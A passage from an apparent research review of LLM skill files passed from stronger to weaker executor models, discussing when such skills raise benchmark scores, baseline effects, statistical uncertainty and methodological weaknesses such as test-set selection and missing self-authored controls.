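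The second explanation, that gains need a procedure that repeats from task to task, has better support. GPT-5.6 Sol's skills helped Qwen3.5-9B on tasks that require a procedure but made no clear difference on short factual questions. Advanced maths also fits this explanation, even though each question needs its own argument, because the questions share a multiple-choice format. One rule in the file that SkillOpt produced for GPT-5.5 is to rank the answer choices by the strength of the theorem and prefer a stronger statement the model can justify to a weaker one that is also true. The model can repeat this procedure across questions on this kind of test, but it would be of little use to somebody who needed a proof.

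An executor must also be able to follow the skill. The same spreadsheet skill from *Branch2Skill* added 31.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for GPT-5.4-mini. Yang and colleagues' human-written file for ALFWorld raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points and lowered the other six models' scores by 0.8 to 16.4. In *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5's skills apparently helped Qwen3.5-9B get further into the tasks but not finish many more of them. It gained more than GPT-5.5 on a score that seems to give partial credit (12.4 points against 10.5), but only 7.8 points in completed tasks, compared with 25.0 for GPT-5.5.

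This sets a minimum capability for the executor, but stronger models don't always gain more. On ALFWorld, larger executors gained more in *SkillBoost*, while smaller ones gained more in *SKILL-DISCO*. In the study by Wang, Yu and colleagues, the weakest of the three main models gained the most from GLM-4.6's library.

A high starting score leaves less room for improvement, which could explain some of these reversals. The tuned files from Yang and colleagues allow a test on the same six models:

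| Executor | ALFWorld, no skill | Gain (points) | SpreadsheetBench, no skill | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 15.6 | 41.4 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73.1 | 12.7 | 36.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.7 | 16.4 | 38.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7 | 22.4 | 38.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34.3 | 35.1 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

On ALFWorld, the gains grow almost steadily as the starting score falls, and each model closed 47% to 73% of the gap to a perfect score. The spreadsheet gains don't follow this pattern. Qwen3.5-4B started more than 90 points below a perfect score and gained 14.6. A high starting score limits how much a model can gain, but a low one can also mean that the model lacks abilities a skill can't supply.

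Models can also lose more on tasks where their starting score is high. Jiang and colleagues report that the largest loss on any task in an early version of SkillsBench was 39.3 points, on a task the models already did well without skills. They suggest that the pack's guidance conflicted with what the models would have done without it.

### Two gains that could be chance

*Work2Skill* has 64 test tasks. Qwen3.5-9B completed 4 without skills, 8 with skills it wrote itself, and 9 with skills written by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's skills therefore beat Qwen's own by one task, or 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 6.0 if the runs are treated as independent samples. Their 7.8-point gain over no skills has a standard error of about 5.3. The true uncertainty may be smaller because every run used the same tasks. But even if Qwen still completed all 4 of its original tasks with GPT-5.5's skills, so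 that only 5 results changed, all 5 would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

GPT-5.4-mini's larger gain of 8.6 points on long documents could still be due to chance. Lan and colleagues tested it on 70 questions, and its score rose from 15 correct answers to 21. The standard error is about 7.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to 23 points. If the same two percentages came from about 200 questions each, the gain would be two standard errors.

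### Weaknesses the studies share

- Many skills come from the training tasks of the benchmark that later tests them. The test tasks are new, but the grader, the file layout and the form of the answers are the same. When researchers move a skill to another benchmark, the gains are often small. *Branch2Skill*'s olympiad skill added 2.8 points on Omni-MATH for both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano.

- Building a skill twice can give different results, yet few studies do it. *WikiSkill* is an exception, with three builds of each set. In two of Yang and colleagues' tests that seem to use identical settings, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5% and 61.3% on maths. Small validation sets add to the problem. For web search, *WikiSkill* has 10 validation tasks, so one lucky answer can get an edit accepted.

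- Some researchers seem to have chosen among versions after seeing the test results. Yang and colleagues' main scores for GPT-5.5 on SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and maths are 87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9%. Each equals the best test score among the settings they tried on the same split. The default settings gave 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3%.

- Some papers highlight relative gains from low baselines. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen3.5-4B's rise on spreadsheets as a factor of 2.6. The model went from 9.3% to 23.9% and still failed three quarters of the tasks.

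- Fourteen of the 24 rows in the first table have no score for skills the executor wrote itself or drew from its own runs. Where Yang and colleagues included this control, it made a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano each edited their own files for two benchmarks, and got 56% to 74% of the gain they got when GPT-5.5 did the editing. Without the control, all of that gain would have looked like the work of the stronger author.
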